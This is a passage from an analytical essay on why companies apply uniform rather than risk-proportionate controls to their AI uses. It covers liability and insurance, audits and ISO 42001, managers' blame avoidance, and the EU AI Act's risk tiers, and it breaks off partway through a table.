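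Krieger and colleagues' examples also suggest why a lawyer might want everyone to follow the same policy. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, a company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives. The judge found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and the woman won. A rule with no exceptions is easier to defend against such a claim than one that depends on a manager's judgment. But a tiered policy would also be defensible if the company applied each tier consistently, so the research is much better evidence for visible policies than for uniform ones.

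This pattern may carry over to AI. A review of Edelman's book *Working Law* notes that American civil rights law bans discrimination in very general terms, and that judges define compliance in reaction to what employers' lawyers show them. Negligence law is at least as general. If the cleaning assistant injures someone, the retailer's lawyer will presumably show the judge an AI policy, a committee and a completed form. But the sample ends in 1999 and covers only discrimination cases, so it can't show how judges will respond to such evidence.

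### Custom, safe harbors and insurers

A defendant can also argue that it did what other companies do. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but usually not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugboat companies supplied them. The custom argument helps a company that bans chatbots only while most other companies ban them too. If most companies adopted four risk tiers, a company with four tiers would have the easier argument.

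Much the same is true of safe harbors, legal provisions that protect a company that has taken specified steps. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business can defend itself against some data breach lawsuits by showing that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The law also says the program's scale should suit the size and resources of the business and the sensitivity of its data. So a safe harbor can reward proportionate controls if legislators write it that way. Colorado enacted a safe harbor for AI but later dropped it.

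Insurance application forms can favor uniform controls, even though insurers pay the claims and so have a reason to care about risk. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an Illinois electronics company, International Control Services, to cancel its cyber insurance. The company had stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides a password) for administrative access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company had used it only to protect its firewall, not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that knows of this case may prefer to install a control everywhere rather than explain on a yes-or-no form why some systems don't need it.

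AI insurance is newer and in some ways cruder. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. For several other kinds of business policy, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to practically any use of AI. These exclusions are uniform too, because they treat the cleaning assistant and the meeting summarizer alike. A company that loses its cover might well ban AI just as broadly.

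Other insurers want to cover AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for agents with AIUC-1, a standard against which companies can have their agents tested and certified. Such certification could favor risk-proportionate controls if premiums fell when a company tested its riskiest agents more thoroughly, but it could also lead companies to apply the same checklist to every agent. There are too few claims so far to know which questions on an insurer's form predict losses, and there is no good evidence on how companies have changed their controls in response to insurers.

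### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. Unlike negligence law, it makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is also liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

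That limit excludes most of what could go wrong in the retailer's three original uses. The directive doesn't cover money lost by a refund agent or discrimination by an applicant screener. If the retailer operated in Europe, the directive would matter mainly for the cleaning assistant, because bad advice about bleach can injure someone.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Two parts of the directive make this easier:

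- Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the defendant has to hand over the relevant evidence it holds, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes.
- A court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to hand over that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

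The defendant can rebut these presumptions, but it needs records to do so. The directive gives companies a reason to keep good records for every AI product that could hurt someone, including products they consider safe. This supports a minimum documentation standard for all such products, but it doesn't justify testing them all equally, because a company that pays for harm whether or not it was careful saves the most money by testing where testing prevents the most harm.

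Disclosure could bring back the problem Viscusi studied, because claimants will be able to see frank internal assessments of risk. The problem is probably smaller in Europe, where judges decide most civil cases without a jury and large punitive awards are rare.

National law still governs claims that depend on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among EU lawmakers over whether to bring the rules back. Meanwhile, a company that sells in several member states has to guess at each country's standard of care and may find it simplest to follow the strictest one everywhere.

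### What prosecutors look for

American prosecutors have said they want compliance efforts to match risk. They use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to help judge a company's program when deciding whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek. Under the September 2024 version, they consider whether the company has tailored its program to its own risks and whether it spends too much time policing low-risk areas instead of high-risk ones. They may give credit for a risk-based program even if it failed to prevent an offense. That version also added questions about how companies manage the risks of AI. If prosecutors investigated the retailer, its 30-question form for every use could count against it.

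The guidance is a good answer to the claim that the law requires uniform controls, but it may not reassure a company that fears a civil lawsuit. It applies to criminal investigations, and most harm from AI will involve no crime. A jury in a negligence case doesn't have to follow it, and often judges a single decision that turned out badly rather than the whole program that prosecutors would consider.

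But uniform controls also carry a legal risk. The retailer's uniform policy requires a person to check every output, yet employees will probably stop checking meeting summaries within weeks, and some may stop checking the cleaning assistant's answers too. American courts often let juries see a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, although breaking a rule doesn't prove negligence. A customer's lawyer could then show the jury the retailer's policy of checking everything and thousands of answers that nobody had checked. A policy that required checks only on the assistant's safety advice would have been easier to follow.

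## How does the need to pass audits favor uniform controls?

Most companies face auditors far more often than juries. A customer may want to see a certificate before signing a contract, a regulator may inspect, and a large company usually has its own internal audit team. These reviewers have little time and didn't build or buy the AI systems they are checking.

Suppose the retailer now has 60 AI systems, and an auditor has three days to check how it controls them. Under the uniform policy, the auditor can ask for 60 completed forms and compare them with the list of systems. Checking each form takes a minute or two and requires no knowledge of AI. If a system has no form, the retailer can't dispute the omission.

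Under the tiered policy, the auditor can check just as quickly that every system has a risk rating, but checking that the ratings are right takes longer. For example, the recruitment team might have rated its screening tool "low risk" because the tool only sorts applications and a person makes every rejection. To judge that rating, the auditor would have to obtain the applicants' data, compare how the tool ranks men and women, and find out whether recruiters ever read the bottom half of the list. This could take all three days, and the recruitment team might still reasonably disagree with the result.

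As with lawsuits, the company may prefer filling in the form because it can prove that it did so. Bank examiners could check when a model was last validated more easily than they could judge a bank's reasons for waiting another year.

### What an outsider can see

In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) calls this quality legibility and describes how governments have changed the world to get more of it. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber their forests would yield. One early forester had assistants walk side by side through a sample plot, marking each tree with a nail colored to show the tree's size. They then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size there were.

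Later foresters replanted the forests to make them easier to count. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of the same age, often of one species, in straight rows. A chief forester could then learn most of what he wanted from tables in his office, and relatively unskilled crews could do the work by following a few written rules. Scott notes that these routines required less discretion than managing a mixed forest did. The first planting grew very well, but the second often did badly, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

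An AI policy designed for auditors has similar attractions, since junior staff can apply it and head office can track it on a spreadsheet. But the foresters were counting wood, which the state wanted, while nobody wants completed forms for their own sake.

Scott's account of land taxes is a closer parallel. A tax map shows where each plot begins and ends, and surveyors can draw it the same way across a whole country. It doesn't show soil quality or what will grow there, which a buyer would ask about first. Scott writes that such judgments are "complex, susceptible to fraud, and easily overtaken by events." Risk ratings have the same three problems. They require expertise, a team can understate the risk to avoid a review, and the refund agent's rating goes out of date when someone connects the agent to the company's bank account.

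Tax officials needed more than the map, however. They also graded land by soil and expected yield, and often cut sample crops to check the grades. Outsiders can therefore audit judgments, but doing so costs more than checking a map. Governments did it because their revenue depended on accurate grades.

Measures that are easy to check can also change what people do. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants built homes with fewer openings in response, and Scott says their health suffered for more than a century. If auditors count human sign-offs on AI output, companies will probably produce more sign-offs, whether or not the signers read the output.

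Uniform measures also help two auditors reach the same answer, which is the kind of consistency bankers wanted from their examiners. Scott cites the historian Theodore Porter, who found a "strong incentive to prefer precise and standardizable measures to highly accurate ones." An expert's opinion of the screening tool may be more accurate than a count of forms, but another expert might form a different opinion.

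### Auditing the system instead of the work

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described a less direct kind of checking than that of Scott's officials, who looked at the land and trees themselves. Starting in the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management, largely because politicians wanted more accountability. An auditor usually can't tell whether a surgeon operates well or a lecturer teaches well, so the auditor checks whether the hospital or university has a system for managing quality and keeps records of using it. Power calls this "the control of control". It works only if organizations produce suitable records, so they change their work to make it auditable.

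Power saw two ways this could go wrong. The audited organization may set up an office that satisfies the auditor while everyone else carries on as before, or the auditor's idea of good work may gradually replace the staff's own. In the first case, an administrator at the retailer would fill in 60 forms that nobody uses. The second seems worse, because the company's three reviewers would start to treat a complete form as a good review, and would spend their time following up on blank fields instead of testing the screening tool.

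*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) revisits three well-known weaknesses that critics found in the book: it concentrates on the UK, it tends to select cases where auditing had the effects it describes, and it has no theory of why those effects last. The choice of cases matters most here, because it means the book can show how auditing distorts an organization but not how often.

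### Why the form and the work drift apart

Twenty years before Power wrote, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organizations adopt a procedure because outsiders consider it proper. Adopting it brings them legitimacy and money, even if it does little for the work. Meyer and Rowan were trying to explain why official procedures often had little to do with daily work. Organizations were usually thought to adopt formal procedures to coordinate complicated tasks, but researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and managers didn't carry out decisions. Adopting a procedure also "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence," which is close to what a company's lawyer might want from an AI policy.

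This creates a conflict because accepted procedures are general and don't always suit the specific work. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even when there are few passengers. An organization wastes effort if it follows every rule closely, but loses legitimacy if it openly drops the rules. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations escape this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the official procedure, letting the real work vary, and not inspecting either too closely. They expect this most where results are hard to judge, as in hospitals, which they say track treatments more readily than cures. AI review fits this description well because the harms it prevents are hard to count.

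Decoupling isn't always bad. One of the retailer's reviewers might skim the form for meeting summaries and spend a week on the applicant screener, yet leave identical records for both. The control would then look uniform on paper but be proportionate to risk in practice. A stricter auditor who demanded proof of a full review for every form could make the company's controls worse by forcing the reviewer to divide the week evenly. But a lax audit would also protect a reviewer who skimmed both forms.

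Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical and explains why companies have official procedures more than why those procedures are uniform. A four-tier policy could be just as ceremonial if auditors came to expect one.

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) suggests that more AI regulation can even leave an organization with less control over its AI, because new oversight bodies make it harder for anyone to act. Suppose customers find a way to make the retailer's refund agent pay them twice. The fraud team notices, but the legal and compliance departments and an AI committee all have a say in switching the agent off, the committee has no power to order it, and the underlying model belongs to a vendor. Frimpong identifies four mechanisms behind this loss of control: scattered authority, committees that are mostly for show, dependence on outside suppliers, and slow procedures.

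The paper turns them into six propositions, which it calls exploratory, but doesn't test any. A test would have to rule out a simpler explanation, that companies with complicated AI bought from outside suppliers attract more regulation and were always harder to control. The hypothesis is also about the amount of governance rather than its uniformity, since five committees could paralyze even a company that sorted its AI into tiers.

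### A vendor that does only what buyers can see

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use game theory to explain why visible compliance and continuing harm can exist together. Their model has a vendor that sells an AI system and a company that buys it. The retailer, for instance, might be buying its applicant screener. Events happen in this order:

1. The vendor chooses how auditable to make the product, *t*, and how much to do to reduce harm, *e*. Auditability includes things like documentation and access for testing.
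2. The buyer accepts the product only if *t* reaches a fixed minimum, such as the one in a procurement checklist. It then decides how closely to monitor the product, *m*.
3. Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing. Usable evidence appears with probability *p* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*), so it is more likely when the product is more auditable or the buyer watches more closely. α and β set how much each of these helps.

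If the vendor makes the sale, its payoff is

B − k₁*t*²/2 − k₂*e*²/2 − λF(θ − *e*)(*p* + Δ).

B is the value of the sale, and the next two terms are the costs of auditability and of reducing harm. The last term is the expected penalty, which depends on the size of penalties (λF), the chance of harm, and the chance that evidence exists. Δ is the extra exposure from independent auditors, who don't need the vendor's cooperation.

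The vendor will set auditability, *t*, exactly at the buyer's minimum, since it would lose the sale by offering less. Extra auditability would bring no more sales, but the vendor would have to pay for more documentation, and regulators would have more evidence to use against it. The buyer would monitor a little less if the documentation were better, but the total chance of evidence would still rise.

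Reducing harm doesn't affect the sale either, so the vendor does it only to lower its expected penalties. When evidence is unlikely, reducing harm gains the vendor little, so it does less than would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance. The problem gets worse when switching vendors is expensive, because a buyer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from finding problems, so it looks for them less.

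Their worked example sets the initial risk at 0.6, the minimum auditability at 0.2, and the costs and most other parameters at 1:

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Buyer's monitoring | Vendor's harm reduction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to switch, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier to switch | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier to switch, with independent audit rights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

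The vendor's documentation is the same in all three settings, so a buyer could not distinguish the settings from it alone. The buyer stops monitoring in the last setting because there is no harm left to find. The table understates the effect of audits in the model, since an audit strength of about 0.42 would eliminate harm even if switching remained very expensive.

These results are theoretical, and Burnat and Davidson chose the parameters for illustration instead of estimating them from data, so the drop from 0.37 to zero is not a forecast. They also warn that audits can become proxy compliance, because auditors and the companies they audit may both benefit from looking rigorous. An auditor who only counted forms would add little to Δ.

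The model also covers visible compliance in general, and a uniform checklist is just one form of that. It has only one product with one level of risk, so it can't compare uniform controls with tiered ones. If buyers had a longer checklist for riskier products, the vendor would presumably do the minimum on each list. The model explains uniform controls only if we also assume that outsiders find it easier to ask for the same things every time, as the auditor with three days does.

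### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

A company can now hire an independent body to audit how it manages AI and certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this standard in December 2023 to help organizations manage the risks of their AI and show that they do so responsibly. The certification is a clear example of what Power meant by the control of control, because it covers the company's management system and not any model or product, as Nexurion's vendor guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, notes.

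ISO 42001 does not require uniform controls. A company assesses its risks, plans how to treat them, and chooses from 38 controls listed in an annex. It records these choices in a Statement of Applicability. *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says auditors check that the chosen controls suit the company's plan for treating risk, that the company had good reasons for leaving others out, and that it documented any controls it added. *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template*, from the vendor Aona, says auditors plan their work around this document and test the evidence for a sample of the adopted controls.

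Whether companies use this freedom depends partly on which choice is easier to defend. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a company has to justify including or excluding each control in the annex. If a control requires only a short written policy, adopting it is probably easier than arguing with an auditor about why it doesn't apply. But an auditor can ask for evidence of any control the company adopts, which gives companies a reason to leave out expensive ones. Companies therefore probably adopt nearly all the controls that consist of paperwork and think harder about the rest.

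The Statement of Applicability also leaves open how thoroughly to apply each control to each system, since it records which controls apply to the organization as a whole. For example, the standard requires an assessment of AI systems' impacts, and the retailer could write two paragraphs about meeting summaries and 40 pages about applicant screening. If an auditor picked both assessments to review, the retailer would have to explain the difference. If both were 20 pages, it would have nothing to explain, even though the assessment of meeting summaries would be far too long and the one for applicant screening too short.

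A well-trained auditor would accept the explanation, and might object to the matching assessments. In July 2025, the same two organizations published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for the bodies that certify companies. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because certification of AI management is a new market. Better-qualified auditors should be more willing to judge a risk rating on its merits, but they will still need time and access to the system.

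It is too early to know whether certification discourages proportionate controls in practice. *ISO 42001 Explained*, by the certification body DQS, says that the number of certified organizations is still growing and that countries are still setting up arrangements for accrediting certifiers. There seems to be no public data on how many controls certified companies leave out, or on whether they write longer assessments for riskier systems. If nearly every company adopted all 38 controls and wrote assessments of the same length regardless of risk, that would be good evidence that certification has this effect.

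### Why outsiders need something to check

An obvious objection is that outsiders could not hold companies accountable without auditable rules. If the retailer told a regulator that it uses good judgment about each system, the regulator could not check whether it did. The retailer could rate all 60 systems "low risk," and nobody outside the company could show that it had broken a rule.

Scott accepts much of this, despite the failures the book describes. Scott writes that a government can't intervene effectively in a society it can't see clearly, whether it wants to plunder people or vaccinate them. American health officials first identified Legionnaires' disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS partly because a network of hospitals was reporting to a central agency. Similarly, a regulator is unlikely to notice that one screening tool rejects older applicants at 30 companies unless all 30 keep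 comparable records.

Burnat and Davidson's model also supports the reply. In the model, raising the minimum auditability reduces harm because the vendor has to supply more of the evidence that could be used against it. Solving their equations with the minimum doubled to 0.4 and switching still expensive gives an expected harm of about 0.25, slightly lower than the 0.27 that easier switching achieves. But a higher minimum reduces harm only if the required documents help someone detect it. If α is zero, meaning that auditability adds nothing to the evidence, a higher minimum raises the vendor's costs without protecting anyone.

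Power has also moved some way toward this view, concluding in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organization's values and may enhance them.

This reply, like Europe's product liability rules, supports keeping uniform records, such as a complete list of systems with a rating and a reason for each, more than it supports giving every system the same review. With a reliable list, the retailer's auditor could spend an hour confirming that nothing was missing and the rest of the three days testing the applicant screener and a few systems chosen at random from those rated low-risk. Tax officials did much the same when they cut sample crops. But this works only if the auditor understands hiring software and the company hands over its applicants' data. An auditor with neither the skill nor the access may check only the forms.

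## How does fear of blame favor uniform controls?

A lawsuit or a failed audit hurts the company, but the people who decide how strictly to review its AI also have their own careers to protect. At the hypothetical retailer, an operations manager might be able to waive the standard six-week review for a project that seems low-risk. If the manager waives it and nothing goes wrong, the project starts sooner, but the manager gets little credit. If the project fails embarrassingly, people will ask who signed the waiver.

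Much of the theory comes from research on government. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One result is a "surrender of discretion," in which politicians give up the power to make a decision even though it could win them credit. For example, a legislature can tie pensions to inflation by formula so nobody has to vote on each increase. A uniform review protects the retailer's manager in a similar way, because it leaves the manager no decision to be blamed for.

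Elected officials seem to judge public managers as harshly as voters judge politicians. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes a study in which Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials performance data. The officials became more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data showed poor results.

The political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), traces how blame avoidance affects public relations, the structure of organizations and their everyday routines. Hood describes four kinds of routine that help officials avoid blame, and each has a likely counterpart in AI policy:

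- Protocolization means following a set procedure instead of using judgment, as when every project fills in the same 30-question form.
- Herding means doing what others in the same position do, such as copying another retailer's policy.
- Individualization moves the risk onto the people who use a service. A company might tell employees that they are personally responsible for anything they produce with AI.
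- Abstinence means not doing the thing that could attract blame, as when a company bans chatbots.

### What the manager stands to lose

Some invented numbers show how far a manager's interests can differ from the organization's. The manager is deciding whether to review an AI tool that answers customers' questions about deliveries. The chance of a serious incident is 1% without a review and 0.8% with one. An incident costs the manager 100 points if it follows a waiver but only 10 if the manager followed the procedure, and the review takes effort worth 0.5. The manager's expected costs are:

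- Waive: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0
- Review: 0.008 × 10 + 0.5 = 0.58

The organization loses 1,000 points per incident and pays 20 for each review, so its expected costs are:

- Waive: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10
- Review: 0.008 × 1,000 + 20 = 28

The manager orders the review, even though it costs the organization almost three times as much as a waiver, because following the procedure greatly reduces the manager's blame and the manager bears very little of the review's cost. If an incident follows a waiver, the manager bears a tenth of the organization's loss. If the manager also bore a tenth of the review's cost, that share would be 2 points instead of 0.5.

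| Change to the example | Manager's cost of waiving | Manager's cost of reviewing | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.58 | Review |
| Same blame (100) with or without a review | 1.0 | 1.3 | Waive |
| Manager bears a tenth of the review's cost | 1.0 | 2.08 | Waive |
| Both of these changes | 1.0 | 2.8 | Waive |
| The review prevents no incidents at all | 1.0 | 0.6 | Review |

Either of the first two changes would lead the manager to grant the waiver. The bottom row is more worrying, because the manager would order a review that did nothing. Almost all of the review's value to the manager comes from having followed the procedure.

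The example also helps explain why a company would treat different uses alike, which the model of uncertain legal standards could explain only with an added assumption. Suppose a review prevents a fifth of incidents, whatever the use. The organization should then review only uses with more than a 10% chance of an incident, but the manager will review any use with more than about a 0.54% chance. A tool with a 1% chance and a tool with a 9% chance therefore get the same review, although the organization would be better off reviewing neither.

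The manager would still waive the review for meeting summaries if their risk was low enough. But a company that allows waivers will probably want a written justification for each one. If writing it takes the manager as much effort as a review, the manager is better off doing the review, however low the risk. An exception process meant to make controls more proportionate could therefore go almost unused.

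This argument depends on how much the procedure protects the manager. In the original example, the manager would grant the waiver if the penalty for an incident after a review were more than 62.5 points instead of 10.

### How often managers admit to defensive decisions

For *C. Y. A* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They defined a defensive decision as one in which a manager passes over the best option for the organization and picks one that protects themselves. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% reported at least five.

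These figures are high for something people have reason to hide, but the sample may not be typical. The organization has about 20,000 managers, and the invitation passed down six levels of management, with each manager asked to forward it to the next. Artinger and colleagues estimate that 1,500 to 2,700 people received it. They consider their results conservative because superiors who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation. But managers frustrated with office politics may have been keener to reply, which would push the figures up.

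The managers' examples also point to motives besides fear of blame. The most common motive, in 35% of the examples, was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior employee who was harming the team, and parts of the team's services stalled for 16 months. Giving in to pressure from superiors accounted for another 19%. Unlike physicians, most of the managers did not see legal consequences as an important reason for deciding defensively. This suggests that these pressures would remain even if nobody could sue.

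The survey didn't cover AI, or whether the defensive option was usually the stricter one. Still, wanting to avoid conflict could favor uniform controls as much as fear of blame does. If the retailer's manager tells the recruitment team that its screening tool needs a month of tests while the marketing team can start tomorrow, the recruitment team will probably complain. The manager can avoid that argument by giving both teams the same form.

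In a survey, managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams tried to learn from failures instead of looking for a culprit. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors in the researchers' statistical model together explained only about 13% of the variation between managers. The survey also can't show whether a culture of blame causes defensive decisions, because people who decide defensively may help create that culture.

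A later experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, presented scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization. Managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined low psychological safety (people don't feel safe admitting mistakes) with a leader who didn't seem authentic. An authentic leader could make up for low psychological safety. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions led the organization to miss opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, but they call this a first estimate, and it covers only one organization.

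Researchers could test whether this explanation applies to AI controls by showing managers the same low-risk project and varying only whether skipping the review required a personal signature. If many more managers chose the review when they had to sign to skip it, fear of blame would be a likely reason.

### Copying other companies

Defensive decisions aren't always cautious. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overpriced but bought it because everyone else was buying. An investor who loses money along with the rest of the market has an easy excuse.

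In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations in the same field become more alike because governments and powerful partners pressure them, their professional staff share the same training, and they copy each other when they are unsure what works. Copying seems especially relevant to AI. In early 2023 few companies could tell how much harm a chatbot might do, so a company that saw its competitors banning chatbots had some reason to do the same. Copying also saved it the work of finding its own answer.

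DiMaggio and Powell were explaining how organizations gain legitimacy, and organizations can copy each other without fearing blame. Fear of blame gives managers another reason to copy, because a manager whose policy matches everyone else's is hard to single out. But as with the custom defense in court, imitation favors uniform controls only while other companies have them. A manager who fears blame might also copy risk tiers badly, taking another company's list of low-risk uses without checking whether it fits. Imitation better explains why companies have similar controls than why one company applies the same controls to all its uses.

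### Why rules stay after the incident

Blame may also affect which rules stay in force. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that requirements on construction sites are easy to add, particularly after an incident or under outside pressure, but hard to remove. After serious incidents, companies often adopted blanket rules that also covered work where the risk didn't exist. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that no longer matched what people did but still applied.

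The safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and their colleagues named this buildup "safety clutter." WorkSafe Queensland's talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it* defines it as safety work that accumulates and persists without making operations safer. Clutter can come from duplicating a task, specifying it in too much detail, or extending a rule to places where it doesn't help. Extending a rule this way turns a proportionate control into a uniform one. If the retailer's refund agent paid a fraudster $50,000, the company might reasonably require a person to approve large refunds. But it might also require a person to approve every action by any AI system, including calendar invitations.

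A manager who adds a rule after an incident can point to it as a response. Removing the rule later saves everyone else a little time, but the manager who removes it takes the blame if something similar happens, even if the rule would not have prevented it. Old rules can also persist without any fear of blame, because in many companies deleting them is nobody's job.

The American rule that airline passengers take off their shoes at security checkpoints is a well-known example of a rule that outlasted the event behind it, though it may still have been useful. In December 2001 a passenger tried to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to the United States. The government introduced the rule in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), and dropped it on July 8, 2025. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said better technology and several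 layers of screening had made the change possible.

For much of that time the rule was not uniform. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) notes that since 2013, passengers who paid about $78 every five years for PreCheck could keep their shoes on. So the government was willing to relax the rule for prescreened travelers 12 years before it dropped the rule for everyone else.

Dropping the rule may have been a mistake. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department's inspector general sent undercover testers through airport checkpoints, and that the resulting classified audit questioned whether the rule had been dropped before the scanners were good enough at finding threats in footwear. WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) reports that Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded in April 2026 that the government reverse what she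 called a "reckless act." She blamed Noem personally, although Noem had left the job the month before.

If the audit is right, the old rule was closing a real gap, and passengers who complained about it for years were partly wrong. Duckworth is a Democrat criticizing a Republican appointee, so the letter isn't a neutral judgment, but it does show the risk an official takes by removing a safeguard. A senator would be very unlikely to write a similar letter about the officials who kept the rule, however many hours passengers spent in line.

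### Judging the decision or the result

Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding managers for making decisions well, whatever the result, because a well-made decision can still turn out badly. This fits an influential review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), which found that people who expect to justify a decision think more carefully and self-critically only under certain conditions. It helps if they know before making up their minds that they will have to justify the decision, if they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed and cares more about how they decided than about the result. When people know what the audience wants, they tend to conform. A manager who knows the boss likes strict reviews may therefore order one without thinking much about the project.

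Later experiments only partly support the preference for judging the process. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga asked people to make predictions from several pieces of information. Holding people accountable for their process improved their predictions when each piece of information mattered separately, but not in more complex tasks where the pieces had to be considered together. Assessing AI risk is probably more like the complex tasks, since the risk depends on the combination of the tool and its purpose.

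In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge. Forecasters learn within weeks or months whether a prediction was right, while a manager who approves AI projects may wait years for a serious incident, which makes it harder to judge that manager by results.

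People in these experiments had to explain their reasoning, but a company may come to treat a completed form as good work, as in Power's account of auditing. Rewarding managers for completed forms would make uniform controls more attractive. To encourage proportionate controls, the company would have to give as much credit for a well-reasoned waiver as for a completed review.

### Why some blame is useful

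Fear of blame also makes people careful. Hood argues that blame is "not all bad" because it can help establish who is responsible. In the forecasting tournament, people who were accountable in any way did better than people who were not. A company where nobody answers for AI failures would probably have too few controls.

The invented example supports this if it includes a riskier use. Suppose the applicant screener has a 10% chance of a serious incident, which a review would cut to 5%, and all the costs stay the same. Waiving the review costs the organization 100 and ordering it costs 70, so the organization prefers the review. A manager who faced no blame would skip it to save 0.5 points of effort.

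Now suppose the manager loses 100 points for an incident whether or not there was a review. For the screener, the manager expects to lose 10 points by waiving the review and 5.5 by ordering it, so the manager orders it. For the delivery tool, the expected losses are 1.0 for waiving and 1.3 for reviewing, so the manager skips the review. Both choices are right for the organization, even though blame after a review is ten times heavier than before. In this example, the excess reviewing happens because managers get less blame if they followed the procedure. But removing that reduction would mean blaming managers for bad luck after a careful review, and many would reasonably refuse to approve anything risky on those terms.

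## Does the EU AI Act make controls proportionate to risk?

A manager who fears blame for waiving a review has a much better defense if the law treats the use as low-risk. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 could provide that defense because it sorts AI systems by risk and puts most of its duties on the high-risk group. The Act's requirements are clearly proportionate to risk between groups, but only partly so within the high-risk group. Much of the relief that lawmakers added in 2026 depends on a company's size, regardless of how much harm its AI could do.

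The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows whether they make AI safer. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the rules will cover stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots, from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

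### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, describes four levels of risk. If the hypothetical retailer opened stores in Europe, its tools would probably fall into three of them:

| Tier | Treatment under the Act | The retailer's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Banned | None |
| High risk | A long list of duties for the company that supplies the system and a shorter one for the company that uses it | The applicant screener |
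| Limited risk | Mainly disclosure, such as telling customers they are dealing with a machine | The refund agent and the cleaning assistant |
| Minimal risk | No specific duties | The meeting summarizer |

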